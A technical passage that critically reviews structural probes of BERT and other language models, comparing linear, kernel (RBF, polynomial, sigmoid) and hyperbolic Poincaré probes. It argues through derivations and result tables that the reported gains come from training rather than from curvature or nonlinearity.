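For vectors with two coordinates, the kernel κ(x, y) = (x·y)² has a feature map that turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁², √2 x₁x₂, x₂²). It sends x = (1, 0) and y = (1, 1) to (1, 0, 0) and (1, √2, 1), whose squared distance is 3. The kernel gives the same result without the feature map, since κ(x, x) − 2κ(x, y) + κ(y, y) = 1 − 2 + 4 = 3. Skipping the feature map saves little work with two coordinates, but some kernels have feature maps with infinitely many dimensions.

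A feature map exists only if the kernel is positive semidefinite, meaning that the matrix of its values for any set of vectors has no negative eigenvalues. Otherwise, the formula can give a negative squared distance.

### Four kernels and two penalties

White and colleagues compared the linear probe with three nonlinear kernels that are common in metric learning, the field concerned with fitting distance functions to data:

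| Kernel | κ(x, y) | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | x·y | none |
| Polynomial | (x·y + c)ᵈ | c zero or more, d a positive whole number |
| Sigmoid | tanh(a x·y + b) | a and b positive |
| RBF | exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²) | the width σ |

The linear kernel gives the original squared distance. The polynomial kernel adds products of coordinates, as in the example above, so it can depend on combinations of features. The RBF (radial basis function) kernel, also called the Gaussian kernel, equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. Its feature map has infinitely many dimensions.

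The sigmoid kernel isn't positive semidefinite in general, even when a and b are positive. White and colleagues keep them positive and state that this solves the problem, but the squared distance can still be negative. For example, if a = 1, b = 0.1, and the transformed vectors of two words have a single coordinate each, 1 and 2, the squared distance is tanh(1.1) − 2 tanh(2.1) + tanh(4.1), or about −0.14. This defect may have contributed to the sigmoid kernel's poor scores.

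They also added two penalties on the matrix A = BᵀB to the training loss. The Frobenius penalty is the sum of the squares of all entries in A, and it keeps those entries small. The trace penalty is the sum of the diagonal entries, and it pushes A towards a lower rank. In terms of the orthogonal probe's scales dₖ, the first equals Σ dₖ⁴ and the second Σ dₖ².

The penalties also make the choice of σ matter more for the RBF kernel. Doubling σ has the same effect on the kernel as halving every entry of B, so without a penalty σ only sets the scale at which training starts.

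### Results in six languages

The experiment used the final layer of multilingual BERT and up to 12,000 sentences per language from the Universal Dependencies treebanks:

| Language | UUAS, linear | UUAS, polynomial | UUAS, sigmoid | UUAS, RBF | DSpr, linear | DSpr, RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.39 | 50.10 | 43.14 | 60.99 | .6737 | .6937 |
| English | 57.96 | 59.67 | 41.62 | 62.77 | .7382 | .7213 |
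| Finnish | 59.90 | 57.12 | 53.14 | 63.08 | .7560 | .7382 |
| Korean | 68.63 | 67.58 | 44.48 | 71.87 | .7026 | .6918 |
| Tamil | 48.52 | 54.43 | 44.30 | 56.96 | .5116 | .5379 |
| Turkish | 58.87 | 55.29 | 51.77 | 61.67 | .6784 | .6841 |

The RBF kernel improves UUAS in all six languages, by 2.6 points in Basque up to 8.4 in Tamil, and every gain is statistically significant. The polynomial kernel helps in English and Tamil but lowers the score in the other four languages, and the sigmoid kernel scores below the linear probe in every language. But the RBF kernel lowers DSpr in English, Finnish and Korean, and the polynomial kernel has the highest DSpr in English (.7635) and Tamil (.5776).

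Several features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from the gains. White and colleagues attribute them to the RBF kernel "in conjunction with regularization", and their results don't separate the effect of the kernel from that of the penalties. They report neither σ nor the penalty weights. They also tested only the final layer, whereas Hewitt and Manning got their best trees from BERT's middle layers. They used no control task, because the existing ones assigned arbitrary answers to words rather than to whole sentences. Limisiewicz and Mareček's random trees would have provided a control for whole sentences.

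### The same matrix gives the same tree

An RBF kernel always gives κ(x, x) = 1, so the distance formula simplifies. Write s for the linear probe's prediction, ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖². The squared RBF distance is then

2 − 2 exp(−s / 2σ²)

This depends on the two words only through s and increases with s. The RBF probe therefore ranks all pairs of words in the same order as the linear probe with the same B, although the two give different numbers. For example, if the linear probe puts "dog" further from "a" than from "chased", the RBF probe does too.

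The decoder depends only on the order of the distances, because Prim's algorithm picks each edge by comparing lengths. A function that preserves this order therefore leaves every choice unchanged. Hall Maudslay and colleagues mention that the ordering of the true distances is enough to recover a tree. *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (2024) contains the related result that a minimum spanning tree stays minimal when every edge length is raised to the same positive power. The same argument applies to the RBF function.

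The faulty prediction from the first section has distances of 0.9 between "a" and "cat", 1.1 between "chased" and "a", and 1.3 between "chased" and "cat". Setting σ so that a linear distance of 1 becomes an RBF distance of 1 changes these to 0.93, 1.07 and 1.19, but the decoder still attaches the determiner to the verb.

DSpr can't change either, because it compares only ranks. The one exception is that very large distances can round to exactly 2 on a computer and become tied, but this mostly affects pairs that the decoder would never join.

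White and colleagues don't discuss this consequence of their formula, which undermines their main inference. If we take the matrix that the RBF probe learned for English, drop the exponential and decode the plain squared distances, we get a linear structural probe with a UUAS of 62.77. Those trees can therefore be read linearly from the vectors, and the usual training produced a worse matrix, which scores 57.96. The gain must come from how the kernel changes training, possibly with help from the penalties.

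The polynomial and sigmoid kernels can change the ranking, because their distances depend on the lengths of the vectors as well as on the gap between them. For example, with c = 0 and d = 2, the polynomial kernel puts x and −x at distance zero, however far apart they are in the original space. These two kernels can express trees that the linear probe can't express with the same B, but neither consistently improves on it. White and colleagues take this as a sign that the RBF kernel succeeds because of its specific structure, which seems right, though that structure has its effect through the loss.

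### How the ceiling changes training

The squared RBF distance is always less than 2, while true tree distances often exceed 2. Every vector has length 1 after the RBF feature map, and the images of distant words approach a right angle to each other, where the squared distance would be 2. White and colleagues suggest that this ceiling may explain why the kernel does better on UUAS than on DSpr.

Let Δ be the true tree distance between two words and d the RBF prediction. The loss for the pair is |Δ − d|. If the words are not neighbors in the tree, Δ is at least 2 and d is always below it, so the loss can be written as

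|Δ − d| = (Δ − 2) + (2 − d)

The first term doesn't depend on B, so it has no influence on training. What remains is the loss for a pair with a true distance of 2. Training an RBF probe on the full table of tree distances is therefore exactly equivalent to training it on a table that contains only ones for neighbors and twos for everything else. (The paper writes its loss with the unsquared distance, which has a ceiling of √2, but the derivation works the same way.)

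In "The dog chased a cat", "The" is two steps from "chased" and four from "a". If a linear probe fitted the sentence perfectly, swapping its predictions for those two distances would raise its total error from 0 to 4. Swapping the corresponding RBF predictions leaves the total error unchanged, since both pairs are non-neighbors. The RBF loss thus doesn't penalize the probe for ranking long distances incorrectly, although the geometry of the vectors may still keep many of them in order.

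The two losses can also favor different arrangements of the same sentence. The example tree is a chain, so the words can lie either along perpendicular steps, as in the construction by Coenen and colleagues, or on a straight line at unit intervals. With the same σ as before, the predictions are:

| True distance | Pairs | Perpendicular, linear | Perpendicular, RBF | Straight line, linear | Straight line, RBF |
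|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.50 | 4 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1.75 | 9 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 1.88 | 16 | 2.00 |
| Total error | | 0 | 6.1 | 30 | 4.4 |

The linear loss is much lower for the perpendicular arrangement than for the straight line. The RBF loss, which cannot fall below 4 here, is lower for the straight line because that arrangement puts non-neighbors further apart. Both arrangements decode to the correct tree.

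On real sentences no matrix fits every distance, so it matters which errors the loss penalizes. A twenty-word sentence has 190 pairs of words, of which only 19 are edges of the tree. The linear loss penalizes errors on the other 171 pairs at full strength, even if the decoder would leave those pairs out of the tree anyway. With the RBF loss, the gradient that training uses to adjust B shrinks towards zero at large distances, so pairs stop counting once they are well apart. This gives more influence to pairs that are close together, which determine the spanning tree.

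The shrinking gradient also means that training barely pulls two true neighbors together if they start far apart. At a linear distance of 10, the RBF distance responds to a small change in the linear distance only 1/512 as strongly as it does at a distance of 1, again with the same σ. The linear probe's loss has no local minima of this kind in A, but the RBF loss lacks that guarantee. The choice of σ therefore probably matters a good deal, and the paper doesn't report it, which is a serious gap for anyone repeating the experiment.

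### A linear probe with a different loss

If the gain comes from training, a linear probe with a suitable loss should show the same pattern. The structured perceptron probe of Hall Maudslay and colleagues comes close to testing this, because it changes only the loss. That loss only requires splitting the pairs into "near" and "far", which is roughly the split that the ceiling produces in the RBF probe.

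The two experiments can be compared, with some caution, because both used the final layer of multilingual BERT and the same release of Universal Dependencies, and the perceptron study's nine languages included all six of the kernel study's. In English, the perceptron raised UUAS by 11.1 points, more than twice the RBF kernel's 4.8. The kernel was more consistent across languages, since the perceptron helped in only seven of nine.

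The perceptron probe also lost more in DSpr, which fell in all nine languages and especially in Japanese and Arabic. Hall Maudslay and colleagues suspect that longer sentences in those two treebanks are the cause. Differences in the random data split or the choice of rank could explain some of the contrast between the two studies. Still, a purely linear probe achieved the larger gain in English, so nonlinear encoding isn't needed to explain that gain.

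The two teams interpreted a higher UUAS differently. Hall Maudslay and colleagues did not conclude that BERT encodes more syntax, and argued only that the perceptron was the better tool. They tentatively preferred UUAS to DSpr, partly because parsing researchers understand UUAS well. White and colleagues treated a similar improvement as evidence about how BERT stores syntax.

A higher UUAS can also reflect knowledge of words rather than of grammar. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) trained the original probe and the perceptron probe on ordinary English, then tested both on sentences in which pseudowords replaced many nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The pseudowords matched the grammatical form of the words they replaced, so the correct trees stayed the same.

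On these sentences, the perceptron probe's UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. With BERT, it still scored 20.4 points above the best baseline that used word vectors without context. The original probe also did worse, and with BERT its lead in DSpr over a baseline that ignores the words fell from .078 to .037.

A probe can evidently join "dog" to "chased" partly because dogs often chase things. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell caution that the drops in performance may reflect weaknesses in the probes rather than in the models, since neither probe saw pseudowords in training. They didn't test the kernel probe, but its training loss concentrates on which words are neighbors, so some of its gain could come from such word associations.

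### The proposed likeness to self-attention

White and colleagues have their own explanation for the RBF kernel's success, which is that it resembles self-attention, the operation by which BERT passes information between words. An attention head multiplies the word vectors by two learned matrices, K and Q, to produce a "key" and a "query" for each word. The attention weight between two words is proportional to

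exp((Khᵢ)·(Qhⱼ) / √m)

where m is the number of dimensions in a key or query. Expanding the distance inside the RBF kernel gives a product of three factors:

exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²) = exp(−‖x‖² / 2σ²) × exp(−‖y‖² / 2σ²) × exp(x·y / σ²)

The last factor has the form of an attention weight if σ² equals √m and B replaces both K and Q. The first two factors have no counterpart in attention. To remove them, White and colleagues assume that every transformed vector Bhᵢ has length 1. This makes both factors constant, so the kernel is proportional to the attention formula.

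If the vectors all had length 1, the probe could not fit a tree. Two such vectors can be at most 2 apart, so the squared linear distance is at most 4. The attention heads of multilingual BERT have 64 dimensions, which makes σ² = 8. The squared RBF distance could then never exceed 2 − 2 exp(−4/16), or 0.44, while even words that are neighbors in the tree should have a squared distance of 1. A longer common length would remove this problem and preserve the proportionality, so the argument only requires equal lengths. Nothing in the training makes the lengths equal, and White and colleagues don't measure them.

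The kernel probe also simplifies attention by using B for both keys and queries. BERT learns K and Q separately, so its score for "dog" as query and "chased" as key can differ from the score with the roles reversed. A kernel is symmetric, so it can't represent that difference.

The experiment used BERT's final layer, whose vectors don't enter any further attention head. White and colleagues argue that these vectors should still resemble the earlier ones, because each layer adds its output to the vectors it receives and so most of the information passes through. This is plausible, but a middle layer would have provided a more direct test.

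Even a perfect resemblance between the RBF kernel and attention would not favor the RBF probe over the linear one. For vectors of equal length, a larger inner product means a smaller distance, so an attention head with K = Q = B would give its highest weights to the words that the linear probe places closest. White and colleagues suggest that simpler metrics may be rough approximations to the RBF space. This is true for small distances, where 2 − 2 exp(−s / 2σ²) is close to s / σ². But the two probes rank distances identically even where the approximation is poor, so a better approximation only improves the numerical match.

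In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) took the comparison with attention further by building a probe with exactly the form of a self-attention head. The probe could extract most of a sentence's syntax tree from BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa. This is better evidence that attention heads could read the tree, because it doesn't depend on equal lengths or on a single matrix. They leave open whether the models use the information.

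### Applying the nonlinearity to each word

Pal and Pawar (2024) proposed a simpler design in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More* after failing to reproduce the kernel probe. They found it unclear how the original paper computed the distance between two words. But White and colleagues give that formula and expand it for the RBF kernel, so the failed attempt is not evidence against their scores.

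In the new design, a function φ acts on each transformed vector separately, and the distance is the ordinary one between the results:

d(i, j) = ‖φ(Bhᵢ) − φ(Bhⱼ)‖

Although both probes share the name "RBF", the kernel probe applies a nonlinear function to the linear distance, whereas this one transforms the coordinates nonlinearly before measuring distance. Squaring each coordinate, for instance, makes 1 and −1 identical. This transformation can change how the pairs rank by distance, so the same-tree argument no longer applies.

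Pal and Pawar's printed RBF formula, exp(−‖Bhᵢ‖² / 2σ²), gives a single number for each word. All the words would then lie on a line, and the minimum spanning tree of distinct points on a line is always a chain. No word could have more than two neighbors, so the probe could never recover the three arcs at "chased" in "The dog chased a cat yesterday". Applying the exponential to each coordinate separately, as the polynomial and sigmoid versions do with their functions, would avoid this. Pal and Pawar's scores suggest that they ran something like this.

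They tested the English BERT models on the English Web Treebank, with σ = 1. On the last layer of BERT, the RBF probe reached a UUAS of 69.71 and the linear probe 66.65. With BERT-large, the RBF probe scored 60.77 and the linear probe 60.10. They report no significance tests, and the difference for BERT-large is small enough to be noise.

Pal and Pawar also support the RBF version with drawings of individual trees, in which colors show the "strength" of each predicted connection. They define strength as the predicted distance divided by the true one. Two neighboring words therefore get a higher strength the further apart the probe places them, so it is hard to read strength as confidence in an edge. The main evidence for the RBF version is the three-point gain in BERT. Both probes in that comparison were trained on tree distances with the usual loss, so a linear probe with a better loss might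 close the gap.

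## The Poincaré probe: measuring tree distance in hyperbolic space

The Poincaré probe multiplies each word vector by a matrix, as the linear probe does, but measures distances in hyperbolic space, a curved space where distances can behave much like those in a tree. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*. On BERT's middle layers, it recovered about three to four percentage points more of the tree's edges than the linear probe, and they took this as a sign that the geometry of BERT's syntax may not be flat. The gain looks real, but curvature probably isn't the cause. For word depth, the Poincaré probe is mathematically the same as the linear one.

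### Why hyperbolic space suits trees

In a tree where every node has two children, the number of nodes doubles at each level, reaching 1,024 at the tenth level below the root. If the tree is drawn on a flat plane with all arcs the same length, the outer levels soon run out of room, because a circle's circumference grows only in proportion to its radius. In the hyperbolic plane, a circle of radius r has a circumference of 2π sinh(r), which grows exponentially. This is only slightly larger than the flat circumference at radius 1 (7.4 against 6.3), but at radius 10 it is about 69,000 against 63.

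Shortest paths in hyperbolic space also behave like paths in a tree. A path between two branches of a tree has to go back to the point where the branches split. In hyperbolic space, the shortest path between two points that are far from the center in different directions bends towards it, and its length is close to the sum of their distances from the center.

To calculate with such a space, we need coordinates for it. *Hyperbolic Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes two models in common use, the Lorentz model and the Poincaré ball. The Poincaré ball puts the whole of hyperbolic space inside a ball. With a radius of 1, which corresponds to a curvature of −1, the distance between two points x and y is

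d(x, y) = arcosh(1 + 2‖x − y‖² / ((1 − ‖x‖²)(1 − ‖y‖²)))

As points approach the edge, the denominator approaches zero and distances grow without limit. Points at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 of the way from the center to the edge have hyperbolic distances of 2.9, 5.3 and 7.6 from the center.

### From a word vector to a point in the ball

A language model's vectors can have any length, so the probe needs a function that moves them into the ball. Chen and colleagues use the exponential map at the center:

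exp₀(v) = tanh(‖v‖) · v / ‖v‖

The vector v is called a tangent vector. It gives a direction and a length of travel from the center, and the map returns the endpoint. The map keeps the direction of v but shortens its length to tanh ‖v‖, which is below 1. The endpoint's hyperbolic distance from the center is 2 artanh(tanh ‖v‖), or 2‖v‖.

Take the tangent vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The map sends them to (0.76, 0) and (0, 0.76), and the distance formula then gives 3.34:

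| | Flat space | Hyperbolic space |
|---|---|---|
| From the center to each point | 1 | 2 |
| Directly between the points | 1.41 | 3.34 |
| Between the points through the center | 2 | 4 |
| Direct path as a share of the path through the center | 71% | 84% |

In a tree with its branching point at the center, the last figure would be 100 percent. When the tangent vectors are three times as long, the hyperbolic share rises to 94 percent, while the flat share stays at 71 percent. Hyperbolic distances therefore resemble tree distances more closely as the points move away from the center.

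The probe applies two matrices, one before the exponential map and one after it:

pᵢ = exp₀(Phᵢ)

qᵢ = Q ⊗ pᵢ

P reduces the word vector hᵢ to 64 numbers, and Q is a 64-by-64 matrix. The symbol ⊗ stands for the Möbius matrix-vector product, the hyperbolic counterpart of ordinary matrix-vector multiplication. It converts a point in the ball back into a tangent vector, multiplies that by the matrix and returns the result to the ball. Applying P and then Q therefore gives qᵢ = exp₀(QPhᵢ), so a single matrix could replace both. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Q is redundant in theory, and say they keep it mainly for numerical stability during training.

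The training loss is the same as the linear probe's, but with the squared hyperbolic distance d(qᵢ, qⱼ)² in place of the squared Euclidean distance. The depth probe fits a word's squared distance from the center of the ball, d(qᵢ, 0)², to the word's depth. If the fit were perfect for "The dog chased a cat", "chased" would lie at the center, "dog" and "cat" at a radius of 0.46, and the two determiners at 0.61.

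The Poincaré probe can rank pairs of words differently from a linear probe with the same matrix, whereas the RBF kernel always ranks them the same way. Two tangent vectors in the same direction with lengths 1 and 3 are 2 apart in flat space and 4 apart in the Poincaré ball. Two perpendicular vectors of length 1.2 are 1.70 apart in flat space and 4.12 apart in the Poincaré ball. The first pair is farther apart than the second in flat space but closer together in the Poincaré ball, so the decoder can build a different tree from the same matrix. A linear probe therefore can't necessarily match the Poincaré probe's UUAS.

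### Scores on the Penn Treebank

Chen and colleagues used Hewitt and Manning's treebank, their data processing and several of their models:

| Vectors | UUAS, linear | UUAS, Poincaré | DSpr, linear | DSpr, Poincaré | Root found, linear (%) | Root found, Poincaré (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 0 | 26.8 | 25.8 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 53.5 |
| Word positions only | 48.9 | 45.7 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
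| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 79.8 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 86.5 | 88.4 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 83.7 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 85.1 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 89.4 | 91.1 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 85.9 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 90.1 | 91.7 |

The Poincaré probe has a higher UUAS than the linear probe on all four sets of contextual vectors, and a slightly lower one on the two baselines in the first rows. Chen and colleagues argue that this contrast separates a probe from a parser, which is meant to score high on any input. A good probe should score high only if the vectors already contain the tree. They conclude that their probe is more sensitive to syntax and that the linear probe may underestimate what BERT encodes.

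These baselines are not very demanding, however. The vectors in ELMo's layer 0 contain no context, and a probe that transforms each word separately cannot add any. The comparison omits Hewitt and Manning's harder baseline, the untrained recurrent layer, which would have shown whether the Poincaré probe also extracts better trees when the context comes from an untrained layer.

In an experiment in the paper's appendix, Chen and colleagues put a GRU, a small recurrent network, in front of both probes and trained each on distance and depth together. On ELMo's layer 0, this raised UUAS from 20.1 to 68.4 for the flat probe and from 19.3 to 74.1 for the hyperbolic one. The jump shows, as they say, how a probe turns into a parser. But the hyperbolic probe also gained more, even though the vectors had no tree in them. The GRU learned to arrange the words during training, and evidently it could fit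 the hyperbolic target more easily. A probe can therefore score higher in hyperbolic space even if the language model has no hyperbolic structure.

The probe's rank had much the same effect as in the original study. Scores stopped improving at about 64 dimensions in both geometries, and the Poincaré probe's lead was largest at low ranks. The Poincaré probe was also better on longer sentences and recovered more of the arcs that span many words. Chen and colleagues interpret this as better recovery of deep syntax, but long arcs aren't necessarily deep. In "The dog that scared the cats runs", the arc between "dog" and "runs" spans five positions but starts at the root.

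They also varied the curvature and found the best results at about −1. As the curvature approached zero, the scores converged on those of the flat probe, as expected, since a space with zero curvature is flat.

Chen and colleagues extended the probe to classify film reviews as positive or negative by the words' distances from two reference points. With those points fixed in advance, the hyperbolic version was 84.5 percent accurate on BERT-base layer 10, and the Euclidean version was 79.1 percent accurate. The gap shrank to 0.7 percentage points when training could adjust the reference points.

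### Whether the tree needs the extra room

Chen and colleagues justify the probe by pointing to the difficulty of fitting trees into Euclidean space. That difficulty applies to plain distance, but the linear probe uses squared distance, which can represent any tree exactly. Its 64 dimensions are enough for any sentence of up to 65 words. The linear probe's errors on such sentences must therefore come from the way BERT arranges its vectors, or from training, since a single matrix has to serve every sentence.

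The argument for hyperbolic space also depends on plain distance. In 2011, Rik Sarkar proved that any tree fits into the hyperbolic plane with as little distortion as desired, provided that the arcs are long enough. We can see why the length matters from "The dog chased a cat yesterday", where "dog", "cat" and "yesterday" are all neighbors of "chased". Put the verb at the center of a plane and its three neighbors around it at equal angles:

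| Length of each arc | Distance between two neighbors in the tree | In the flat plane | In the hyperbolic plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.73 | 1.79 |
| 5 | 10 | 8.66 | 9.71 |

At an arc length of 1, curvature hardly helps. At 5, the hyperbolic plane is within 3 percent of the tree.

The Poincaré probe, however, fits the squared distance. If plain hyperbolic distances matched tree distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, as Sarkar's theorem allows after rescaling, their squares would be 1, 4, 9 and 16, and the loss would be large. To fit the tree distances, the plain distances must equal their square roots, which keeps all the words near the center. A word at depth 5 then lies only 2.24 from the root, where a hyperbolic circle is about twice as long as a flat circle of the same radius. If the probe fitted plain distances, the word would lie 5 from the root, where the hyperbolic circle is 15 times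 as long as the flat one. Squaring therefore loses most of the extra room that hyperbolic space offers.

Curvature also changes the angles at which branches should meet. In flat space, "dog" and "cat" have a squared distance of 2 if the arcs from "chased" to each of them are perpendicular. In the ball, a right angle gives 2.29, and the angle has to be about 82 degrees to give 2. So curvature could still help if BERT's branches tended to meet at slightly less than a right angle. That benefit would depend on BERT's vectors and would not show a general advantage of hyperbolic space for trees. Chen and colleagues don't measure the angles.

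The crowding argument is more plausible when the probe has very few dimensions. Chen and colleagues trained two-dimensional probes on distance and depth together, mainly to draw trees:

| Curvature | UUAS | DSpr | Root found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (flat) | 24.3 | 0.51 | 77.6 |
| −0.1 | 38.7 | 0.68 | 80.6 |
| −0.5 | 39.1 | 0.69 | 80.8 |
| −1 | 40.5 | 0.70 | 81.5 |

The hyperbolic probe scores 40.5, which is 16 points above the flat probe but below the 48.9 obtained by joining each word to the next. A curvature of −0.1 is enough to gain 14 of the 16 points. At that curvature, a circle of radius 2.24 has a circumference only 9 percent longer than in flat space, compared with 107 percent at −1. It's hard to see how so little extra room could account for 14 points. The words may have ended up much further from the center than their depths require, or the flat probe may have trained badly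 in two dimensions.

### Flat probes with a nonlinear step

The most direct evidence against curvature as the cause comes from another of Chen and colleagues' own experiments. They gave the flat probe a second matrix and put a standard nonlinear function between the two, which they considered a fairer comparison with the Poincaré probe. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, while the sigmoid and tanh functions squash each number into a fixed range. The UUAS scores were:

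| Vectors | Flat, no nonlinearity | Flat, ReLU | Flat, sigmoid | Flat, tanh | Poincaré |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18.7 | 21.5 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 19.9 |
| ELMo, layer 0 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 29.8 | 29.6 | 25.8 |
| Word positions only | 48.3 | 48.5 | 47.8 | 48.2 | 45.7 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.9 | 84.0 | 84.5 | 84.0 | 83.7 |
| BERT-base minus ELMo, layer 0 | 53.2 | 54.5 | 54.7 | 54.4 | 57.9 |

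On BERT, all three nonlinear probes in flat space match or slightly exceed the Poincaré probe, with the same DSpr of 0.88. A probe can therefore get the whole improvement on BERT without curvature if it transforms the vectors nonlinearly before measuring distances. The Poincaré probe's exponential map is also nonlinear, since it compresses the length of each vector with tanh.

In the first column, the linear probe scores 79.9, almost exactly Hewitt and Manning's 79.8, so a different training routine doesn't by itself explain the gain of about four points. A different loss still might, because the perceptron loss alone raised a linear probe's English UUAS on multilingual BERT by much more than that.

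The last row is the best argument for the Poincaré probe. The flat nonlinear probes also gain about three points on ELMo's layer 0, where there is no tree to find, and the Poincaré probe doesn't. Its lead over that baseline is more than three points larger than theirs. It also effectively uses a single matrix, whereas the nonlinear function in the flat probes keeps their two matrices from merging into one. The exponential map may therefore be a good restricted way to add nonlinearity to a probe, whatever the geometry of BERT. Chen and colleagues write that they cannot conclude that BERT's syntactic subspaces are hyperbolic.

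### The depth probe is linear

Depth is a simpler case because it involves only distances from the center, and the exponential map preserves those up to a factor of 2. The following derivation is not in the paper but follows directly from its equations. Since qᵢ = exp₀(QPhᵢ), the length of qᵢ is tanh ‖QPhᵢ‖, and

d(qᵢ, 0) = 2 artanh(tanh ‖QPhᵢ‖) = 2‖QPhᵢ‖

d(qᵢ, 0)² = 4‖QPhᵢ‖² = ‖Bhᵢ‖², with B = 2QP

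The last expression is Hewitt and Manning's depth probe. For any P and Q, there is a matrix B that gives each word the same predicted depth as P and Q do, and for any B of rank 64 or less, there are matching matrices P and Q. This holds at any curvature −c, because the distance formula removes the factor of √c that the exponential map introduces.

The released code appears to agree with the derivation. In its documentation, Chen and colleagues state which lines implement which equations, and they take the hyperbolic distance from Geoopt, an open-source library for curved spaces. In the library's current version, the functions for the exponential map, the Möbius product and the distance from the center combine to give exactly 4‖QPh‖². (The library's written description of the exponential map has ‖v‖/2 where the code has ‖v‖. That version would change the factor from 4 to 1 and leave the probe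 just as linear.)

Rounding could in principle break the equivalence, because points very close to the edge of the ball are hard to store accurately. Geoopt includes a function that moves such points back to a radius of 0.996 in 32-bit arithmetic. But the squared distance from the center to a point at that radius is about 39, far more than the depth of almost any word in a newspaper sentence.

Curvature therefore cannot explain why root accuracy on BERT-base rose from 88.0 to 91.3 percent. The linear figures in Chen and colleagues' main table match those Hewitt and Manning published in 2019, so they seem to have compared a new training run with an old one. The new run differed in several ways that could matter. It learned the product of two matrices instead of a single matrix, which changes the path gradient descent takes even when the set of possible probes is the same. It also limited the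 rank to 64 and took BERT's vectors from a newer software library. Chen and colleagues didn't fix the random seeds. They recommend looking at the mean and variance over several runs but don't report either in the paper.

The same reasoning applies to the baseline, ELMo's layer 0, where the rank correlation between predicted and true depth fell from 0.56 for the linear probe to 0.49 for the Poincaré probe. Chen and colleagues treat low baseline scores as evidence for the Poincaré probe, but the probe's geometry can't have caused this drop.

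The result supports the view that syntax is linearly readable. A linear probe with B = 2QP finds the root in 91.3 percent of sentences, which is better than the 2019 figure suggested.

The equivalence doesn't extend to distances between two words, which depend on the angle between their vectors as well as on the vectors' lengths. It also doesn't determine what happens when one probe learns both tasks, because the probe's matrix then has to fit distances that depend on curvature. With joint training, the Poincaré probe found the root in 88.6 percent of sentences and the flat probe in 83.3 percent. Both probes scored about six points lower on UUAS than with separate training.

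### Fitting the distance without squaring it

If hyperbolic space helps because trees fit it well, the benefit should be clearest with plain distances, where the theory applies. Auyespek, Mach and Assylbekov (2021) ran this experiment in *Hyperbolic Embedding for Finding Syntax in BERT*. They trained Chen and colleagues' probe without squaring, on a parsed English treebank from Universal Dependencies, and added two probes that use other functions to move vectors into the ball:

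g(x) = x / √(1 + ‖x‖²) and h(x) = x / (1 + √(1 + ‖x‖²))

They call g the gnomonic mapping and h the hyperboloid mapping. With the exponential map, a vector's distance from the center is twice its length. With the other two it is 2 arsinh(‖x‖) and arsinh(‖x‖), which grow only logarithmically for long vectors. Their best results were:

| Probe | Distance fitted | UUAS | DSpr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | squared, flat | 79.17 | 0.809 |
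| Gnomonic mapping | plain, hyperbolic | 78.51 | 0.838 |
| Hyperboloid mapping | plain, hyperbolic | 78.51 | 0.839 |
| Exponential map | plain, hyperbolic | 78.82 | 0.840 |

The three hyperbolic probes are within 0.3 points of one another in UUAS, so the choice of mapping hardly matters. All three score slightly below the linear probe in UUAS but about three points above it in DSpr, the same margin as in Chen and colleagues' results. They therefore order the distances better without recovering more edges. At low ranks, they do recover more edges than the linear probe, but the scores grow closer above 16 dimensions.

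Auyespek and colleagues' results support the claim that plain hyperbolic distance does about as well as squared Euclidean distance. This is narrower than their conclusion that hyperbolic space fits tree-structured data better than Euclidean space. The finding is still useful because a plain distance of 3 is easier to interpret as three arcs than a distance of 1.73 that has to be squared. They don't report results for a flat probe with plain distances, which they would have needed to isolate the effect of curvature.

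The Poincaré probe also doesn't fully test the theorem, because its setup doesn't allow the longer arcs that the theorem relies on. The loss compares predicted distances directly with numbers of arcs, so every arc should have a length of 1, and the curvature is fixed at −1. At this length, the three neighbors of "chased" in the earlier example, which should be 2 apart, were 1.79 apart in the hyperbolic plane and 1.73 in the flat one. Adding dimensions doesn't remove the need for longer arcs, because two neighbors are exactly 2 apart only if they lie in opposite directions, and three can't all be opposite one another. A probe with a trainable curvature or scale could lengthen the arcs and would be a better test.

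The two studies used different treebanks, so small differences between their results mean little. Still, the edge gain appeared with squared distances and not with plain ones, which is the reverse of what the low-distortion theorem would lead us to expect.

### Hyperbolic probes of newer models

The 2026 syntax probes covered earlier still use squared Euclidean distance. The newer hyperbolic work studies other kinds of hierarchy, especially the steps of a reasoning process.

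*Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning*, a 2026 workshop paper, compares flat and hyperbolic probes on two models built on the same Qwen2.5 base: a reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 family and an ordinary instruction-tuned model. The hyperbolic probes performed steadily across all layers, while the flat probes got much worse at the last layer of the reasoning model but not of the other model. The paper links this drop to compressed representations in the late layers and recommends hyperbolic probes because they are more robust.

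According to *What Hyperbolic Geometry Reveals About How LLMs Reason*, an account by the paper's author, the data were 1,000 logic problems whose solutions form simple chains of one to five steps. The hyperbolic probe mapped the model's activations into a five-dimensional ball and predicted how many steps apart two points in the reasoning were. A chain has no branches and fits exactly on a straight line, so flat space was enough to represent it. If the hyperbolic probe is more robust, the more likely reason is how it handles the scale of the vectors. It squashes their lengths, and its training setup also uses spectral normalization and rescales the largest distances to keep the numbers stable.

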